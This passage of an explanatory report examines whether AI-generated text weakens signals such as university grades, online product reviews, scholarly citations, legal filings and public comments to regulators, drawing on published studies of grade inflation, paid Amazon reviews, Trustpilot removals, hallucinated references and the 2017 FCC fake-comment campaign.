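Universities were inflating grades long before ChatGPT. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, notes that A's made up 24 percent of Harvard's grades in 2005 and 60 percent in 2025. An A used to place a student's work in the top quarter, but now places it only in the top three fifths. Earlier research attributes grade inflation to causes such as lecturers' fear of bad student evaluations and competition between universities to place their graduates. Most of this rise can be explained without AI, since ChatGPT existed for only the last three of those twenty years.

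In his own study of assisted work, Chirikov examined about 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He used course descriptions published just before ChatGPT's release to calculate how much of each course consisted of writing and coding, the tasks AI does best. He then compared how grades changed in courses with more and less of this work.

After ChatGPT's release, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in one with none. Few courses are at either extreme. Writing and coding made up 24 percent of the tasks in an average course, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points. Across all courses, the share of A's rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

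The most likely explanation for the rise in A's is that AI did some of the homework. If students had earned those A's by learning more with AI's help, their exam results should have improved too. But Chirikov found that the rise occurred almost entirely in courses where homework counted for more than 30 percent of the grade. In the others, the estimated effect was under 2 points and could easily have been chance. Courses with more oral presentations, which AI was much less able to do for students, showed no comparable rise.

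For courses that depend on homework, this result supports the view that AI-generated text debases grades. Lecturers apparently kept giving A's to work that looked as good as before, although it now revealed less about the student. The small effect in exam-based courses supports the opposing view that reliable signals can survive, and suggests that supervised tests protect them. Chirikov did not follow students into jobs, so his figures do not show how much worse grades have become at predicting job performance, or whether employers have begun to discount them. Doing so would be difficult, because a transcript seldom shows how much of a grade came from homework.

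Forged diplomas are a different problem, and grade records can't show whether AI has made them more common. AI can help a forger write a convincing letter to go with a false certificate, but it doesn't add the forger's name to the university's list of graduates, so an employer who checks that list can reject the forgery without judging any text. Forgery therefore threatens employers mainly when they don't check or when the university is itself a sham. Checking doesn't protect them from an A earned with AI, because the university will truthfully confirm the grade.

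## Are online reviews losing their value?

When proposals on Freelancer.com became less informative, employers relied more on reputation scores, which depend partly on reviews. Reviews therefore matter more as other written signals weaken, but sellers were buying them long before ChatGPT. How that trade worked shows which parts of review fraud AI can make cheaper.

### How Amazon sellers bought reviews

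*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers in private Facebook groups in 2019 and 2020. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

A seller would post a picture of the product and give interested members search terms instead of a link, so that they would find it on Amazon as an ordinary shopper would. The reviewer paid full price, ideally waited ten days, and posted a long five-star review with photos. The seller then refunded her through PayPal. Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase" because she had bought the product. Sellers accepted only people in the United States whose Amazon accounts already had a history of reviews. Finding such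 people was a business in itself, and three quarters of the paid reviewers in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) said they had first learned of the trade from targeted Facebook advertisements.

He et al. calculate what one fake review costs a seller. The seller gives away a product, refunds the sales tax, and pays PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission on the sale. The table applies their rates to their example of two $25 products, in which the lower-quality product costs less to make.

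| | Lower-quality product | Higher-quality product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the product | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Sales tax | $1.64 | $1.64 |
| PayPal fee | $0.73 | $0.73 |
| Amazon's commission | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on each genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to pay for the review | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Spence argued that a signal is believable only if it costs good senders less than bad ones. Fake reviews fail this condition because the seller of the worse product pays less for one and recovers the money after fewer sales.

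After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' ratings fell below where they had started, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. The rise was sharpest for new products, which had the most reason to seek a few early reviews. These results count against a theory some economists had suggested, that fake reviews might still be informative because makers of good products could use them like advertising to get noticed. If that were so, the products should have kept their high ratings.

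Fake reviews temporarily raised ratings and sales. Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. Some of those sales were to the fake reviewers, and sellers also advertised more and cut prices. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just beforehand did not get the higher ratings, and they sold less well than products whose sellers had bought reviews at other times.

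Amazon deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on these products, compared with 23 percent on competing ones. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, and half of the Facebook campaigns ended within six days.

### What AI makes cheaper

The list of costs doesn't include writing. For about 15 percent of products, sellers added a cash payment to the refund, averaging $6.24. Even if all of that money paid for the writing, getting the text for free would save sellers only about 94 cents per review on average, or less than 5 percent of the cost for the cheaper product in the table. Reviewers who can generate the text in seconds might also accept less than a full refund. AI doesn't supply the product, the established account or a person willing to lend that account. AI agents that can use a browser may make accounts cheaper to run, but a purchase still needs a payment and a delivery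 address.

Writing is a much larger part of the work of faking a review on sites that don't require proof of purchase, such as Trustpilot, where customers review businesses. A faker there needs only an account and some text, so using AI to generate the text removes one of the two main tasks.

Proof of purchase also discourages attacks on rivals. To post a verified one-star review of a competitor's $25 product, a seller would have to spend about $27, most of which would go to the competitor. The benefit would be spread among all the other sellers of similar products. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) reports that Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups bought only positive reviews. Unverified reviews lack this deterrent, so AI should affect them most, and some of the additional fakes should be negative.

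### Telling AI-written reviews from human ones

Shoppers could ignore AI-written reviews if they could recognise them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can, using 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 reviews written by ChatGPT's o1 model. They first studied how people write reviews, then told the model to vary the length, use slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They showed 288 adults in the United Kingdom all 50 reviews in random order, usually with the product information beside them, and asked them to judge each one real or fake.

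Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Their average confidence was 67, but those who were more confident or more familiar with AI were no more accurate.

Seven leading models from early 2025 scored between 36 and 50 percent on the same task. Most classified nearly every review as real, and Grok-3 labeled none as fake.

| | People | Seven AI models |
|---|---|---|
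| Human-written reviews judged real | 66% | 83% |
| AI-written reviews judged fake | 36% | 9% |

A shopper who ignored every review she suspected of being AI-written would therefore throw out about a third of the human-written reviews and keep nearly two thirds of the AI-written ones. If a tenth of all reviews were AI-written, just under a tenth of the reviews she kept would still be AI-written.

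People made consistent mistakes, tending to suspect reviews with high ratings, even human-written ones, and to believe critical reviews, even AI-written ones. This scepticism would give some protection against a seller who praises his own product, but very little against one who attacks a rival. The models were more inclined to trust long reviews, which a faker can produce as easily as short ones.

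The experiment used only 25 AI-written reviews from a single model, so the exact percentages could easily differ with another set. Newer models may detect more AI-written reviews, but they also write better ones. Participants could not see the reviewer's other activity, which a careful shopper might look up. The researchers also treated every review from Amazon as real, so they would have counted a paid review from a Facebook group as real. People wrote the fakes that He and colleagues studied, so recognising AI-written text would not have helped shoppers avoid them.

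### Judging the account instead of the text

Fake reviewers are easier to find by what their accounts do than by what they write. The paid reviewers in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* belonged to an average of six Facebook groups each, so the same people often worked for several sellers. Products with paid reviews therefore share reviewers with one another more often than other products do. Hollenbeck told the magazine Nautilus that sellers who buy reviews can be identified "with high accuracy" from this network of shared reviewers.

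Hollenbeck and his colleagues studied Facebook groups from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Meng and colleagues' experiment suggests that wording is a poor way to spot AI-written fake reviews. But fakers who use AI still need accounts, and those accounts leave a record of what they reviewed and when.

A site can see these patterns across millions of accounts, so it can check each review with much less effort than a shopper who sees only one product page, provided that the company running it wants to check.

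### Signs of AI on Trustpilot

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for evidence of AI-written reviews without trying to identify individual ones. They obtained 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. About 60 percent were verified, meaning that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience.

The researchers compared reviews from the seven days before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. They assumed that people who use AI to write fake reviews mostly post unverified ones. A change in customers' general mood should affect both verified and unverified reviews, so a change in unverified reviews alone would point to AI.

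After these dates, unverified reviews became slightly more negative compared with verified ones. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect was strongest three to five days after the event. It came mainly from new models, with little sign of a response to price cuts. Days on which a company received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews also briefly became slightly more common.

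Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses use AI to attack competitors, which fits the economics of unverified reviews. They also consider that businesses may praise themselves just as often, but that Trustpilot catches those fakes more reliably. The effect was concentrated among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. A few one-star reviews can badly damage a business that has few others, and drawing even a small share of customers away from a very large business may be worth the effort.

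The evidence is indirect, and parts of it fit the explanation poorly. A better model stays available after its first week, so if it helped fakers, the change in ratings should have lasted, but ratings soon began to recover. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but found no significant change in similarity. The clearest results come from only four dates in 2024 when OpenAI released a model without cutting the price of another. A change in how Trustpilot filtered reviews could also have contributed.

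The method measures only what changed in the week after each event. It misses AI-written reviews that fakers were already posting at a steady rate, and those that Trustpilot removed. The total amount of AI-written fraud could therefore be much larger than these small shifts.

### Why removals are a poor measure of fraud

By its own count, Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11 percent of the 70 million it received, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The 2024 removals were about 7 percent of the 61 million reviews posted that year, a total given in a company announcement in SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI to deceive people on a larger scale.

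But the number of removals depends on both how many fake reviews people submit and how many Trustpilot catches. The technology news site TechInformed reports that Trustpilot credited better detection systems for a 53 percent rise in automatic removals in 2024. By 2025, automated systems accounted for 91 percent of all removals, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026).

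The following invented scenarios all produce exactly the removals that Trustpilot reported:

| | Fakes submitted, 2024 and 2025 | Share caught, 2024 and 2025 | Fakes left on the site, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraud, better detection | 10 million, 10 million | 45%, 78% | 5.5 million, 2.2 million |
| More fraud, same detection | 5 million, 8.7 million | 90%, 90% | 0.5 million, 0.9 million |
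| More fraud, worse detection | 6 million, 13 million | 75%, 60% | 1.5 million, 5.2 million |

The site's reviews became more trustworthy in the first scenario and much less trustworthy in the third. In the third, about 8 percent of the reviews published in 2025 would be fake. By the earlier dilution formula, that would lower the chance that a five-star product is good from 80 percent to about 76 percent. The scenarios assume that every removed review was fake, but some were probably honest.

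Finding out which scenario is closest would require an independent check of the reviews that stayed up. The UK consumer group Which? has shown that some obvious fakes stay up. Its investigators found two five-star reviews, posted by different accounts within two days, that said in French that the company and its reviews were fake. They also found a business rated 4.9 stars where 91 percent of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot said it had removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved. A few examples cannot show how common such fakes are, but these stayed up without needing AI to make them convincing.

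Fake reviews that are not removed may now influence people who never visit the site hosting them. Business Quarter describes research for Trustpilot that examined 804,491 answers from AI systems and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. An AI summary that treats all the reviews alike would count the fake ones as genuine, just as an average rating does.

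### Rules and incentives

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued a weight-loss supplement company in 2019 for buying fake reviews on Amazon. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written reviews attributed to customers who don't exist. The agency can seek civil penalties for knowing violations. In December 2025 it warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule, but the letters imposed no penalties. Many of the sellers may also be hard to reach, since 84 percent of those that He and colleagues could trace through US trademark records were in mainland China.

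The American rule targets those who make or buy fake reviews and largely exempts sites that only host them. British law puts more responsibility on the sites. Since April 2025, it has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

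Sites may need this pressure, because removing fakes can cost them money. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) built an economic model of Amazon shoppers, using data on products that bought reviews and a survey asking shoppers how common they thought fakes were. In the model, fake reviews hurt shoppers, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and ultimately harm the site too. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, quietly deleting fakes is the worst policy for the site's short-run revenue. The site loses sales of the overrated products, and shoppers who don't know about the deletions trust the remaining reviews no more than before. The most profitable policy is to persuade the public that the site polices reviews strictly, while blocking only enough fakes to make that believable.

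Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews stay up, according to *Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. The bureau has made no finding against Amazon. Osborne also says that honest sellers lose customers to rivals who buy ratings, and are tempted to buy them too. If they do, the result is pooling, in which good and bad products have equally high ratings.

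### Whether ratings still predict quality

Nobody appears to have measured whether ratings predict product quality less well now than before ChatGPT. A good test would compare the ratings of similar products before and after late 2022 with something fakers cannot easily influence, such as return rates or laboratory tests. It would also separate verified from unverified reviews, since AI should affect the unverified ones more.

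Sales data alone would not show whether reviews are losing their value, because ratings can keep driving sales after they stop reflecting quality. That would be debasement in the full sense, with shoppers still trusting the ratings as much as before. If ratings predicted both quality and sales less well, shoppers would at least have begun to discount them. Even then, sales are an imperfect guide to what shoppers believe. Hollenbeck told Nautilus that he often buys products whose sellers are almost certainly paying for reviews, and whose ratings he considers meaningless, because he has little to lose on something that costs less than $20.

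Gandhi and colleagues' model suggests that, at least with the older kind of fake, most of the harm to shoppers came from believing false reviews and buying worse products. Distrust of reviews also led to bad choices, but sellers who could rely less on their ratings had to compete more on price, which made up for much of the loss. Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* also models a market in which fakes blend in with real reviews and still persuade people.

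The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where reputation scores predicted five-star ratings almost as well after ChatGPT's release as before. Those scores reflect jobs freelancers completed on the site, so inflating them takes more than writing text. But because the predicted outcome is also a rating, the comparison might not reveal whether clients had become more generous to everyone or some had arranged fake jobs for their friends.

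## Can citations and scholarly writing still be trusted?

Citations are easier to check than reviews, because anyone can look up a reference but shoppers can rarely find out whether a reviewer bought the product. Citations therefore show how AI-generated text affects a signal that is partly easy to check.

Suppose a medical article states that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a 2019 trial. The citation suggests that the trial exists, that its results support the claim and, if hundreds of other articles cite it too, that researchers consider it important. Finding the trial with a search engine takes about a minute. Checking whether it supports the claim can take an hour, because somebody has to read and understand it. A reader would have to examine the articles that cite the trial to learn whether it deserves its citations. AI can undermine all three inferences by inventing a source,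 by attaching a real source to the wrong claim, and by making it easy to produce papers that exist mainly to cite others.

### How common are invented references?

A language model asked for a source may invent one that looks real, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 references did not exist. Published papers contain a much smaller share of nonexistent references, because authors add their own references and remove some of the false ones.

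Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, posted online before peer review, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were journal articles from the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They looked for references whose titles matched nothing in scholarly databases. Typing errors and obscure sources had caused some mismatches even before ChatGPT, so they counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025, this increase had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN.

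Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a second large audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) used software to rank about 4,000 publications by how suspicious their references looked, then checked the hundred most suspicious by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from three conferences on language technology. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) checked 50 surveys of research on language models.

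| Study | What it checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020 to 2025 | An estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 |
| Topaz's audit | 97.1 million references, 2023 to early 2026 | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 65 publications with an invalid reference (1.6%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Nearly 18,000 conference papers, 2024 and 2025 | Suspect references in about 0.3% of papers in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025 |
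| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 surveys, 2025 to 2026 | 13 invented references (0.14%) |

The two largest studies examined the same archive, but their rates of invented references differ by a factor of about twenty. In late 2025, Topaz's audit found roughly one invented reference in 7,700 checked, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was one in 370. One reason is that Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation that Practical Neurology notes in its report on the audit. Invented references often lack one, so the audit probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if real but obscure sources also became more common after 2022.

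İlter's study shows how wrong such counts can be. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17 percent of references in the surveys could not be traced. A reader's question prompted him to check again, and in November he corrected the figure to 0.14 percent. His software had garbled many identifiers when reading the references from PDF files, which made those references look invented. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four that did contain invented ones.

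The growth in invented references is easier to establish than how common they are. Both large studies applied the same test to every year, so closer scrutiny can't explain the rise. In Topaz's audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Neither study proves that AI is the cause, and Topaz also mentions paper mills, firms that sell fabricated papers. But Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which makes AI the most likely explanation for most of the increase. These papers mostly reflect the tools of 2025 or earlier, because a biomedical paper typically takes three to seven months to appear.

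Carelessness seems to be more common than wholesale fabrication. Topaz told Retraction Watch, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. Some authors may have started with real sources. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe a commentary that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identification numbers to format as references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found.

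Readers have little reason to check for invented references because they are so rare. If one reference in 370 is invented and checking one takes a minute, a reader who checks them all spends about six hours for each fake she finds. That is worthwhile only if each fake would otherwise have wasted more than six hours of her time. A journal, like a shopping site, can check once on behalf of every reader.

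### Invented cases in court

A lawyer has a much stronger reason to look up the other side's citations, since exposing a fake can discredit an opponent. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions about such errors, which contained 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

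Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the database in October and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American. People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The number involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

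These totals can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI, so it misses every fake that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, either. Some of the growth since 2024 must come from judges and opponents learning what to look for, and from the search Charlotin began in April 2025. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

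The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Between 10 October and Robert's article in late November, the database grew by 150 cases, more than the 117 it listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were apparently older decisions, and the third-quarter figure may still rise.

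### Real sources that don't support the claim

Better models may invent fewer sources but still misdescribe real ones. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, whose brief cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When he learned this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

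Errors like this are common among the court decisions that Charlotin tracks. Invented citations are the most common problem, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Specialised software reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before they answer, still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time.

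Zhao and colleagues believe that, in scholarly writing, real references attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented references. They also say that reliable methods for detecting these mismatches are still under development. Scholars misrepresented one another's work long before ChatGPT, so a high error rate today would not by itself show that AI had made things worse. Showing that would require reading papers from before and after 2022 with the same care, which takes far more work than matching titles against a database.

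Some fake references combine parts of real publications with false details, such as a real paper's subject with invented authors. İlter found nine of these. Two carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so a reader who clicked on the link would find a real paper on the right subject. Software that compared authors' names flagged only two of the nine.

### What a citation count still measures

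Universities and funders rely on citation counts, which count every citation equally, whatever its quality. Invented references probably distort these counts only slightly, because a reference to a nonexistent paper adds nothing to a real paper's count unless a database confuses the two. AI recommendations of real works could distort the counts more. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references also cited more prominent authors in their genuine references than similar papers did. If AI keeps suggesting the same famous authors, a high citation count will partly measure how often models mention an author.

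An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests the opposite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' references before and after those authors apparently began using AI. The works they cited afterwards were on average about four months newer and no more highly cited. The two studies looked at different people, since most authors who use AI don't leave invented references in their papers, and the studies' data end more than a year apart. It's therefore unclear whether AI is concentrating citations on famous authors or spreading them more widely.

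Paper mills could do more harm to citation counts than hallucinated references do. A mill that produces 200 fabricated papers, each citing five articles by a paying client, gives that client 1,000 extra citations. The cited articles all exist, so checking the references would reveal nothing wrong. AI makes the 200 papers much cheaper to write, but the mill still has to get them published.

The evidence that AI is causing this on a large scale is thin. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz describes a suspicious group of 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The same two authors' names recurred, and the papers contained 15 invented references across several unrelated fields. But Naddaf and Quill report that nobody knows how much fabricated papers contribute to the number of invented references. A count of invented references would also miss citations to a client's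 real work. The prediction that raw citation counts should suffer more than most signals is plausible but untested.

### Does polished prose still go with better papers?

Editors and referees also judge papers partly by how they are written. In a *Science* paper, Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still makes sense. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To find papers written with AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the wording of the originals and the rewrites, and then searched later abstracts for the same differences.

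They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. They judged quality by whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, but among papers with signs of AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published. Papers with signs of AI also had more complex prose on average.

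The reversal appeared on all three websites and in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers used referees' scores to measure the quality of the submissions. Promotional language showed the same pattern.

A reader who knew which papers were AI-assisted could still learn something from complex prose, by treating it as a warning in those papers and a good sign in the rest. Most readers don't know, and the two relationships partly cancel out when the papers are mixed. The relationship may reverse because very complex prose shows that AI wrote most of the text, and authors with little to report may be more willing to let it.

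The study can't establish that AI caused the change, because authors chose whether to use it. The detector checked only abstracts and would miss AI text that authors had edited heavily. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, especially for preprints that had only a few months to be accepted by a journal. Current models can write plainly when asked, so complex writing may no longer be a warning sign even in AI-assisted papers, though it would not become a sign of quality again.

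Authors also posted more papers once they began using AI. Compared with similar authors who didn't use it, their output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. Scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, probably because writing in English had taken them longer. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will turn to authors' reputations and universities instead. As on Freelancer.com, where employers reacted similarly, this would hurt newcomers, including many of the people AI had helped.

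More papers also mean more work for referees, who can use AI as well. Editors take a referee's report as evidence that somebody competent has read the paper. If AI wrote the report, they can no longer assume that, even if the comments are sensible. AI-written reports would also weaken any study that uses referees' scores to measure quality, including the ICLR comparison, since a model might give higher scores for the same polish that misleads people. Kusumegi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could help by checking claims and looking for inconsistent methods, and an editor could use these checks without treating them as a referee's opinion.

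### What publishers and courts have done

Several publishers now screen references automatically, but people still have to check the results. For ICLR's 2026 conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, from about 1,000 manuscripts, for checking by hand. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference, but did not tell *Nature* how many there were. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, found that only 30 of 464 suspect references were demonstrably invented.

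Penalties for fake references vary widely. ArXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains hallucinated references, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Mind Matters' *Bogus AI-gen citations are multiplying rapidly in research*. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and that those authors may not resubmit the work. Two former editors of medical journals want journals to retract every published paper that contains an invented reference. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on an invented reference.

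Publishers seldom correct or retract the affected papers. At the time of Topaz's audit, they had done neither for 98 percent of them.

Checks before publication work better, though it's hard to say how much. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells screening software, says it flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. Yet when Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, they estimated that 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Both findings can be true, because the second covers only accepted papers. Journals may reject many poor manuscripts with fake references but rarely correct the reference lists of those they publish. ArXiv's moderators similarly reject papers with unusually many invented references, but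 an estimated 79 percent of the invented references submitted to the site still appear there.

Courts can punish the person who signed the filing. Vaquill counted 116 professional sanctions among the 587 American cases involving lawyers. The median payment was $3,000 in the 158 cases with a recorded sum. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Another lawyer deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the legal claims they had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, and the case led to the largest sum in the American data, about $110,000.

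It's unclear whether these sanctions deter anyone. Cases involving American lawyers kept rising after the first fines, and Charlotin attributes the recent decline mainly to better software. Invented cases don't always mislead the court. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers who cite them still win because they are right on the merits. But the opposing side must still spend time and money looking for cases that don't exist.

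### Does checking restore the signal?

If 0.27 percent of references are invented, a reader who assumes without checking that a cited source exists will be right more than 99 percent of the time. That loss is small, close to the lowest estimate of the share of their silver that English coins lost to wear and clipping in a year. Citations need checking again, but they are far from debased as a sign that a source exists, and checking is easy enough for journals and courts to do routinely.

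Checking whether a reference is real could become less reliable if nobody removes the fake ones. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that appear only because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a reference as real if several papers had cited the same title, so it would have accepted an invented source that enough authors had copied.

A reference list is also weaker evidence of the author's work than it used to be, even when every source exists. Even an author who read only the abstracts once had to do some searching to find forty relevant sources. AI can now supply forty real ones in seconds, so a list may pass every automatic check although the author has opened none of the sources. Journals could ask authors to quote the passage that supports each important claim, as careful lawyers already do. A referee could then check the claim in minutes instead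 of an hour, although she would still have to open the source to confirm that the passage was real and in context.

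## Does written testimony still carry weight?

A reader can look up a citation in a minute, but checking a letter from a member of the public requires finding the person named at the bottom and asking whether she sent it. Comments to regulators, letters to legislators, consumer complaints and witness statements all depend on the person named in them, but readers draw different conclusions about that person from each kind of document.

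| Statement | What the reader infers | What AI weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| Comment to a regulator | Real people hold this view of the proposal | The assumption that differently worded comments come from different people |
| Letter to a legislator | A constituent cares enough about the issue to write | The assumption that writing took effort |
| Complaint about a company | A customer lost money or got bad service | The link between a clear, detailed account and a strong claim |
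| Witness or victim statement | The person saw or suffered what she describes and will answer for it | The assumption that the details come from her own memory |

### Eighteen million fake comments without AI

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

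Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The marketing firms working on the campaign copied names and addresses they already had, while claiming to have recruited supporters. One firm used personal details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Nobody has identified the source of another 1.6 million.

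Analysts found much of this without judging how the comments were written. Pew Research Center calculated that seven texts made up 38 percent of all submissions, and that 57 percent of comments used temporary or duplicate email addresses. Radio World reported that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, and only 3 percent of all comments had definitely passed the FCC's email check.

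In HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked*, the data scientist Jeff Kao reports that one campaign used mail merge, which fills a fixed template with interchangeable phrases, to make 1.3 million comments to the FCC look like individual letters. He also found about 800,000 comments that resembled no form letter or template. Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) used these to study the views of people who wrote their own comments. In a sample of 1,000 that researchers read by hand, 99.7 percent opposed the repeal of net neutrality, according to Techdirt's *99.7% Of Original Comments Opposed FCC Repeal Of Net Neutrality* (2018).

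That sample does not represent the public, since people who write their own comments tend to have strong views, and many real people send form letters. But in 2017 original wording was a fairly good sign that a person had made some effort. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argued in 2021 that investigators had caught the fraud because it was crude, and that AI would make genuine-looking comments possible on the same scale. A campaign can now give each of 8.5 million fakes its own wording, so Kao's filter would let them through. But AI doesn't supply real people's names or consent, and checks on email addresses and arrival times would still work.

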